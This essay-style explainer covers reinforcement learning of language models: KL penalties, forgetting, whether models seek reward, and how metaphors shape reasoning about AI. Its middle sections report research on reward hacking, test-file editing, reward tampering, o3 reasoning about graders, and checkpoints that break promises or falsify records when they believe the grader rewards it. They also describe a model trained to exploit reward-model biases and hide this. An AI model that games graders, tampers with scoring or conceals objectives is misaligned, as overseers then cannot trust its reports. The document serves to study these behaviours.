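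A larger β can protect variety, but only the variety that the starting model had. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on several tasks and compared the penalty with replay, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model was already varied, scoring 0.91 on the study's measure of diversity. After training with a strong penalty (β = 0.3), the model scored 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay. It also found a solution within eight tries 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than with replay. On MathIR, the same penalty reduced success within eight tries to 20.7%, while replay reached 81.6%.

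*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, had predicted roughly this. It argues that staying close to the starting model preserves useful variety if that model is capable, but hinders learning if it is weak. The same would presumably be true of a school that required every student to stay close to last year's essays.

### How much does the penalty protect?

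Aouad and colleagues describe limiting the model's drift from its starting point as the consensus way to counter overoptimisation. The evidence that the drift penalty does much beyond keeping the model close to that starting point is weaker than their description suggests.

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β, and found that the true reward, which they measured with a gold model's score, depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A policy that reached 10 nats under a strong penalty was no better than one that reached 10 nats with no penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping the run early, and the team switched it off for all their other experiments.

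The nonsense answer is consistent with this. A policy that has learned to give it at β = 1 has drifted about 13 nats, and an engineer who had stopped the run after one or two nats would have avoided it without using any penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even the runs at β = 0 were constrained in some way.

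Kwa and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which also applies to early stopping. Suppose the reference model writes a certain faulty answer once in a billion tries and the grader scores it at one million. A policy that writes it once in 10,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 100. It has drifted only about 0.001 nats, so even at β = 4 the penalty is 0.004 points. Users would see thousands of answers before noticing a change, and on average the answers would be no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can always achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little drift. When scores are light-tailed, limiting drift also limits the gain in score.

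They found no such policy in practice. Their search for high-scoring text turned up strings so unlikely that writing the best of them 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Their proof shows only that these policies exist, and training may never find one. The proof does suggest capping the score as a simple precaution. With a cap of 20 points, the faulty answer in the example would add 0.002 to the average, which is less than the penalty at β = 4.

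Some evidence also supports using the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents that operate graphical interfaces, using rewards for single steps, and compared runs with and without a small penalty. With the penalty, the agents' results on recorded steps better predicted whether they would complete whole tasks live. The range of actions they tried fell sharply when the penalty was removed. Neither result shows that the penalty makes up for a bad grader, but developers are more likely to notice one if they can trust the tests on recorded steps.

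### Forgetting old skills

The penalty is also meant to stop a model from losing old skills while it learns a new one. How much it loses does seem to depend on how far it moves from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that had learned the new skill equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost almost nothing, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost a good deal, most of all after the maths training.

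For a cleaner test, they used a tiny network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Its KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

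All of this happened without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which were already fairly likely, while supervised examples can come from anywhere. Lambert cites a case in which researchers trained models to navigate using compass directions and tested them on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, and supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

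*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. But it found a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting, and some models that drifted further forgot less. Distance from the starting model is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it probably doesn't fully determine how much a model forgets.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

A penalty for moving away from the starting model is harder to justify if reinforcement learning stays fairly close by itself and the grader is a program that checks answers. Lambert notes that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models are. The developers of *GLM-5* (2026), a large language model built for programming and long tasks, removed the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI also trains its Kimi models, up to K3, without one.

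Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer's command line. The team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in mathematics, where β = 0.04 delayed collapse but gave clearly lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) takes a middle course and anchors the policy to a moving average of itself, so the reference model gradually follows the policy during training.

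Teams that train agents now worry more about a different gap, between the software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights. The two can give the same token different probabilities, and the errors build up over tasks of 20 turns or more. GLM-5's engineers ignore any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

They still used the earlier model, though. Training for one goal after another had worn away skills from previous stages, so they added a last stage to recover those skills by distilling saved copies from the earlier stages back into the finished model.

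## Does the model want a good grade?

Describing the language model as a student who works for better grades gives it a motive, and blends three claims that need separate evidence.

Training selects for high scores by construction, because the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking is also fairly common in trained models. Neither fact implies that the model wants a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming model that learns to mark every difficult test as one to skip. The model could do this without ever reasoning about how anyone scores its work.

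The remaining claim is that models are reward-seeking: they choose what to do because of what they believe their grader rewards. "Belief" here means information in the model that affects its behaviour, whether or not the model experiences anything. A student who works for grades is reward-seeking. Whether language models are was a mostly theoretical question until 2026.

### Reinforcement without a goal

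Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against assuming that a model wants reward. Many researchers had expected a clever enough system to end up pursuing reward itself. Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can't have both, and he saw no good reason to expect one by default.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen whatever computations led it to put the rubbish away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. But training has not yet strengthened any tendency to press it, and a robot that plans to keep rooms tidy has a reason not to, since the resulting updates could train it to press the button instead of tidying.

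To explain why thoughts about reward wouldn't get reinforced early on, Turner asks why we wouldn't also expect the robot, if it works in a blue room, to end up pursuing blue walls. Training can only strengthen a line of reasoning that already occurs, and an untrained robot has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls.

Turner argues that training that keeps whatever scores highest favours systems that aim at anything that reliably accompanies a high score, such as clean floors, as much as systems that aim at the score itself. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. This weakens the common argument that selection must favour reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking can't happen. Turner expected trained systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as some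 people do.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), by Sam Ringer, argues that training is better understood as selection than as an incentive, because the model never sees its score. People often explain reinforcement learning as giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, so that it sits to get more biscuits. Ringer's alternative is to tell 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do, and kill the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit.

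Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and kept running right. Running right had earned as much reward as heading for the coin, so training did not favour one over the other.

The breeding story has its own faults. Reinforcement learning usually changes one network a little at a time, so the result depends on which small changes are available along the way, as well as on which possible network would score highest. Readers of Ringer's post also pointed out that a biscuit never enters a dog's brain. Its taste triggers signals that alter connections there, and a well-trained dog keeps sitting after the biscuits stop. The breeding story also isn't needed to explain CoinRun. A dog given only sums whose answer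 is six may learn to put its paw on the six whether or not it gets a biscuit.

One difference remains despite these objections. A dog can remember the last biscuit and expect another, but a language model doesn't remember being rewarded, so it needs another source of information about what its grader rewards.

The distinction also matters for safety. Ringer describes two ways training could produce deception. In the first, people may approve of misleading answers because they don't realize the answers are misleading, and training makes such answers more likely without giving the model any goal. ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 could have arisen in much this way. In the second, training may produce a model that pursues a goal of its own that usually coincides with a high score, and deceiving people may help it reach that goal.

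### What pretraining changes

Turner's robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model's pretraining data includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, advice on passing exams and speculation about machines that cheat. Turner's 2022 essay mentions pretrained language models only as a case still to analyse.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, considers this a serious gap. A model that imitates people learned to do so from text by authors who plan and pursue goals. If it is capable enough, it can work out what earns reward and plan accordingly, even if the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

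The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* explains Gwern's argument with a simple example. A network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the network receives no input, reinforcement learning teaches it to pull left. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until it has had a good deal more training.

Engineers can also train a network that receives its recent rewards as input, swapping the levers often during training. If they then freeze its weights and swap the levers again, the network pulls the wrong one a few times, perhaps five, before switching. The same kind of training rule has produced a network that tracks which lever gives rewards. Gwern adds that if the input included a sign showing which lever gave rewards, the network would learn to use the sign and wouldn't need the failed pulls.

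A language model in training normally isn't shown its past rewards, but its prompts often contain something like the sign. For instance, a programming task may come with tests that the program has to pass. Gwern's example proves that a simple training rule can produce a policy that adapts to its reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether language models are such policies.

Turner has since conceded part of this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022. One reason is that language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it. Another is that models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act it out.

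Turner hasn't changed his view on the main point. Most of what people call reward hacking consists of unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers straight into a program, rather than pursuit of the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, the model almost never did so.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser, and has said what would refute this. A published result would have to show a system that, across varied tasks, chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The system must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so, and it must try to influence the scoring itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns the score. Refuting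 a further prediction would also require evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about AI in the pretraining text.

This is a high bar. A model that always wrote what it thought its grader liked, but didn't tamper with the scoring system, would be thoroughly reward-seeking and still wouldn't refute Turner.

### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's training. Because o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, they could look for reasoning about grading. They examined checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable.

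Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training had included no such tests. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero. A broader category of reasoning, "metagaming", rose on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the situation described in the prompt.

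Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming became more common even on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives did matter. In one test, reasoning about being evaluated grew over training when the prompt said that a score above a certain threshold would prevent the model's release, but not when it said that a score below the threshold would prevent release.

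Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the same period of training. So a model can reason more about graders without cheating more, and it can also skip difficult tests without reasoning about graders at all. The researchers also found no sign of the villainous persona that some other kinds of training produce, and they say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

Later safety training had mixed effects. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down the old ones. On an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test about preventing release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from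 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model turns they sampled from ChatGPT.

One critic argued that the category is badly defined. Any capable model draws conclusions about where its input came from, the critic said, and only the person who wrote the prompt knows which ones are supposed to be off limits. Some of the tests even include questions about the model's own oversight, which it can hardly answer without thinking about oversight. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the concept was crude but defended the clear cases, in which the model reasons about whether a monitor will catch it even though the task doesn't mention one.

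The critic seems right about the borderline cases. They make any single percentage hard to interpret, but they don't obviously explain why the percentage would rise during training.

Thinking about a grader can also be innocent. In a discussion of *RL Creates Split Personas*, a participant observed that clever exam-takers often know how to write out a solution to earn the marks. A candidate who shows every step for that reason can still know the subject. To test whether a model's choices depend on the grader, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

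### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, ran such an experiment in July 2026 and describe it in full in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

The researchers trained the model to believe that the grader had a particular preference, using thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers written as if this were true. The documents described only the preference and never showed a model acting on it, because the model could simply have copied that behaviour. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because models tend to recognise this as a test, and some then avoid the preference because they conclude that whoever grades the test would want them to.

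The first version of the method failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain programming style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like something may assume that users like it too.

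The final version therefore trains two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. One learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other learns the reverse. The choice of quotation mark doesn't affect how the code runs.

| What guides the model | Copy 1: grader prefers single, users prefer double | Copy 2: grader prefers double, users prefer single | Grader gap |
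|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | Single | Double | Positive |
| Users' preference | Double | Single | Negative |
| Its own habits | No change | No change | Zero |

The grader gap is the percentage of programs in which the first copy uses single quotation marks minus the percentage in which the second copy does. If these were 80% and 30% (invented figures), the gap would be 50 percentage points.

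Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log odds:

gap = ln [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two copies.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, again without safety training. On three matters of programming style, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and also set those last three against one another. This required 36 trained copies for each checkpoint.

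The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew between the early and late checkpoints against every opponent. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, though they should have grown as well if the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python exercises and on a test involving a promise, but weaker and less certain on two other tests that the team examined closely.

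### When the grader rewards honesty

The team then tested something more important than quotation marks. In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

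| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

At the late checkpoint, the model mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, whichever side the leadership was on. In a second test, about falsifying reports, the gap was similarly small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

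The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing at any cost did not make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Its honesty was real in that it kept the promise, but it depended on a belief about the grader that other documents could reverse.

### How far to trust the measure

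To check that the grader gap measures what it should, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers explain that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the change in a gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size.

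Redwood Research, another AI safety group, provided a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to produce two models that cheat by editing the files containing the tests. On one style choice, between two ways of building a list, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

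The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model follows a grader's preferences about lists, so training on test-file editing seems to have taught something broader. The effect was generally smaller on other tests, and sometimes absent for Kimi K2.5.

Published criticism of the July study is fair on several points. The experiment measures behaviour, not the network's internal workings. The example transcripts are cherry-picked and labelled as such, though the paper also gives totals. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The preferences attributed to OpenAI's leadership are also odd, and a model might well doubt that the executives have a strict policy on quotation marks.

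The researchers accept that differences between the documents could bias a gap, but reply that every checkpoint received the same documents, so these differences can't explain why the gap grew over training. That holds as long as later checkpoints were no more likely than earlier ones to accept one party's documents as true. The team also had to adjust its method extensively before it worked, which would make a result of zero on a new model hard to interpret. All the evidence of growth comes from one training run, on mostly short tasks.

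The critic of the metagaming study found the July results interesting but raised a different problem. METR, which tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. But the critic used that model nearly every day and hardly ever saw it cheat. If it pursued a grader's approval everywhere, it would be almost useless, because it would keep searching for answer keys in conversations that don't have any.

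The critic therefore separates reflexes from pursuit. A model that repeats stock phrases after a user has asked it to stop is showing a reflex, which training rewarded and which now persists whatever anyone wants. Pursuit adapts to the situation, and the critic expects to see it mainly where a task resembles a graded exercise. Other users' reports of frequent cheating when models work for hours without supervision are consistent with this view. So is the July study, which treats reward-seeking as behavior that a model may show in some situations and not in others.

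Some evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When its researchers suppressed the corresponding activity in Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell, though its behaviour changed mostly in style and presentation.

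*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a rougher experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when it was told that a machine would grade its answer with its activity when it was told that a person would. Pushing the activity towards machine grading changed how often the model lied, took violent actions and hacked rewards in safety tests. The researchers were confident of the effect but unsure how to interpret it.

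### Teaching the motive on purpose

Anthropic had shown a year earlier that developers can deliberately instil this sort of motive through training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the company trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model to test methods for finding hidden objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica so that others could practise on it.

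Like the July experiment, the original work used documents to teach the model what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. A language model can therefore act on beliefs about its grader, but the work doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this result, because the engineers were trying to produce it.

Other work at Anthropic in 2025 found that how training is framed to a model affects what it learns from cheating. When researchers rewarded a model for hacks that it could tell were unwanted, it also began to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misbehavior.

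The model can get the same reward for the same hack in both cases, but it isn't disobeying anyone if the prompt permits the hack. Training is then less likely to strengthen a general disregard for instructions along with the hack. Similarly, a teacher can invite a class to find the flaws in an exam and praise whoever finds the worst one without encouraging cheating. Højmark and colleagues say the protection is only partial, citing later work in which the training still led to undesirable behaviour.

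The classroom analogy helps explain why a sentence of permission could matter so much, since everyone knows that the same act means something different when the teacher has allowed it. Thinking of training only as a score that changes weights wouldn't lead us to expect this result. That description is still correct, because an update changes the probability of an answer given its prompt, and the prompts differ.

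### Can we still say that the learner has no intent?

The learning algorithm has no plans, so it doesn't want a good grade. When a trained model has a particular fault, such as padding its answers or mentioning goblins where they don't belong, it is still sensible to start by assuming that the model wasn't trying to get a good grade either.

It no longer holds as a general statement about trained models. By the late checkpoint, what o3 did with a promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, even when that conflicted with what its developer supposedly wanted. If "intent" means choosing an action because of its expected result, this is reasonable evidence of intent, at least on those tests. Intent in this sense doesn't require feelings about grades, and the experiment doesn't show whether o3 sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else,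 which also varies among students.

It would be just as wrong to say in general that the model wants a good grade. The early checkpoint in the same run responded only weakly to beliefs about the grader, and models that cheat on graded exercises can behave quite differently in conversation. The 2026 experiments also haven't refuted Turner's prediction. In the promise test, the choice that earned reward for dishonesty also finished the task, and the model didn't interfere with the scoring.

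Reinforcement learning can therefore work without producing an intention to score well, though it sometimes produces one. Developers can't tell which has happened from good behaviour alone. A late checkpoint that believes its grader rewards honesty keeps its promise about nine times in ten, but a model that would keep its promise regardless of what the grader rewards might do so just as often.

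## Do analogies change how people reason about AI, including those who build it?

The classroom analogy can mislead people only if it affects how they think. Readers might treat it as a figure of speech and reach the conclusions they would have reached anyway. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors affect reasoning, and their best-known experiments are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

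Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that crime was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the answers in the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The rest favoured social reforms such as better schools.

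Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most. Most named the statistics. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers found the effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. If that is right, asking readers whether an analogy swayed them won't reveal much.

In the 2011 experiments, changing one word in the report's opening sentence was enough to change people's answers. When the word was "beast", 71% favoured enforcement, compared with 54% when it was "virus". Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect. When the metaphor came first, 40% of the beast group chose to look further into police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When the same sentence came last, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau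 and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret whatever follows. By that reasoning, an explainer built around a classroom from its first paragraph would be likely to shape how readers interpret the rest.

Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran three experiments with about 250 people each and a fourth with 1,026. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and they had participants rank five possible measures. Calling crime a beast, a virus or a problem made no detectable difference. In the two experiments that also asked for rankings beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

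Replying to Steen and colleagues, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the conflicting results to one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. Steen and colleagues had counted these as enforcement, as the original studies did. But on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, the public's average rating of such programmes had fallen from 59 to 37 by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own and counted the programmes as reform. The beast group then chose enforcement 34.0% of the time and the virus group 29.6%. Under the old count, the metaphors seemed to have the opposite effect, so the result depends a good deal on how researchers classify one ambiguous option.

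Their last experiment avoids that problem by offering only two choices, more police patrols or school reform. Among 521 people, 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group chose patrols. That gap of about 8 points is less than half the original 18 and much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. The 2011 paper, by contrast, had reported that a metaphor could matter more than party.

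*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) had 115 participants and found the effect only under favourable conditions. The effect was statistically significant in a test for a difference in the predicted direction alone, but not when the researchers included the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

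A single metaphor probably shifts some people's reasoning, but by less than the first experiments suggested. Across persuasion studies from 2001 to 2015, metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with an average correlation of about 0.09.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Critics of human-like language about AI often assume that it makes people trust the technology too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this on 954 people using eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two shopping assistants. They described one randomly chosen product in each pair in human-like language and avoided such language for the other. Participants chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give users better results.

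Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the human-like description. There was a hint of an effect in the first of two rounds. When asked about their own trust, people chose the description that presented a product as thinking or knowing in about 57% of cases. Inie and colleagues didn't want to read too much into one round, so in the second they attached each kind of wording to different products. They concluded that the combination of product and wording mattered more than human-like language by itself. The forced choice shows only which of two products people trust more, and someone can pick one while trusting neither.

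*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and asked about broader opinions. Its 815 American participants each read seven or eight pages about AI from news articles, press releases and white papers. The researchers had edited the main texts into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

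The wording had little or no effect on any of these opinions. To check whether people's opinions about AI could change at all in a session that took 38 minutes on average, the researchers gave another group articles warning of catastrophe. Those readers' views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. A text's claims about AI therefore mattered more than whether it used words like "think". Hou and colleagues leave open whether human-like language gradually affects people who encounter it every day.

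Descriptions may have more influence when people then use the system. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) studied how a metaphor for an AI agent sets people's expectations before they use it, and how those expectations affect their judgment of it, in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. People preferred agents that seemed less competent, according to a later summary in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This may be because an agent can more easily exceed the expectations set by a modest description.

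None of these experiments tested the classroom analogy. They measured trust and opinion, but the analogy is more likely to give people wrong beliefs about how training works. To test that, researchers could give one group the story of the teacher, assistant and student, give another a plain account of the same length, and ask both to predict what happens in new cases. For example, they could ask whether a model that scores badly receives an explanation, or whether a reward model can ask annotators about their preference for jargon. The classroom group might do worse on those questions and better on others, such as why a cheap stand-in for human judgement is useful.

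### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". Over 12 months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024, they collected 11,790 usable answers and sorted them into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a friend, a god and a thief. They also used language models to estimate how human, warm and competent each answer made AI sound.

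Over that period the answers became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer by these measures. Perceived competence didn't keep pace. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blogger's survey of the research, reports that it declined in the journal version of the study, published in January 2026.

People's metaphors, together with the impressions they conveyed, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% in willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. But someone who already distrusts AI companies has a good reason to choose "thief", so we can't tell from the survey whether the metaphor affected trust or the reverse. Although the survey gives a good picture of how Americans think about AI, it provides very little evidence about what would happen if explainers changed their analogies.

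### Naming a program after what it should do

Unlike members of the public, researchers and engineers can spoil a training run if they misunderstand training, and they take much of their vocabulary from human life. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues against naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce.

McDermott had no objection to a name like "sort" in ordinary programming, because anyone can check whether the routine puts a list in order. But nobody knew how to write a routine that understood language. A researcher who called a program's main loop "understand" had assumed what the program still had to demonstrate, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 did some part of understanding. A name that described the operation, such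 as finding intersections in a network, would also work, because people could then argue about whether that operation amounts to understanding.

Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 against assuming that models want reward, has applied the warning to the vocabulary of AI alignment. "Reward" sounds like something a model would find attractive. Saying that training "incentivises" a model suggests that the model considers the reward and acts to get it, but in fact the algorithm uses the reward to change the model. Turner also lists "agent", "optimal", "learning" and "hallucination" as risky terms. Turner accepts that researchers need some of these words to communicate, but recommends replacing them in private thought. The 2022 essay tried "cognition-updater" in place of "reward".

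The same exercise works on the classroom analogy. "The student works for better grades" becomes "an algorithm changes G0034's weights in proportion to a number", which no longer suggests that G0034 wants the number. But the rewording also removes a hypothesis worth testing, since experiments in 2026 found a model whose choices did depend on what it believed its grader rewarded. The term "cognition-updater" implies Turner's view of what reward does, much as "reward" implies the opposite view.

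### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner has also described a case where one of these terms did confuse people. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined "reward hacking" broadly enough to cover two different kinds of behaviour. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and three tests check the result. One model writes a program that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers. Another writes no program and overwrites the scoring code so that it always reports full marks. The first has found an unintended solution, which researchers also call specification gaming, while the second has tampered with the score.

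Turner's 2022 essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. By 2025, language models were often writing test answers straight into their programs, and people asked Turner whether all this reward hacking meant that reward was the optimisation target after all. Their reasoning seems to have gone like this:

1. Models often hack rewards.
2. A model that hacks rewards is pursuing the reward signal.
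3. So models often pursue the reward signal.

The evidence for the first statement was about unintended solutions, while the second statement is plausible only for tampering. The argument looks valid only because both statements use the term "reward hacking".

Turner nearly accepted the conclusion too, and drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions had been wrong, but then remembered that the essay hadn't been about unintended solutions. The evidence on tampering supported the essay. In the Anthropic experiment designed to lead a Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

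This is unusually good evidence that a word caused an error, because an expert had started to write down a specific bad inference. It is still one person's account, and Turner was using it to support an essay's argument. Turner also thinks few people would have drawn the conclusion if everyone had said "specification gaming", but nobody has tested this. Some readers may have had a better argument in mind, since a model that constantly games its tests is at least responding to them.

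The two terms don't clearly separate every case. Redwood Research's cheating models edited the files that contained the tests, which interferes with the scoring but could still be a narrow trick that training happened to reinforce. A model can also choose answers to please its grader without tampering with anything.

The classroom analogy might have prevented this confusion. Anyone who has been to school can tell a pupil who memorises leaked answers from one who breaks into the office to change the marks, and wouldn't take widespread memorising as proof that pupils were changing marks. But the analogy would have introduced a different mistake, because both pupils know that they are cheating, and a model that returns stored answers may not.

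### Is it only shorthand?

Most complaints about AI vocabulary aren't supported by a comparable episode. The Making Science Public survey describes a 2022 paper by Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton, who argue that familiar terms can mislead designers of AI systems. "Learning" may lead them to expect a model to generalise as a person would, and "bias" may suggest that an unbiased model is possible. A designer could easily make either mistake, but showing that the word caused it would require finding a designer who made the mistake and wouldn't have made it if the term had been different.

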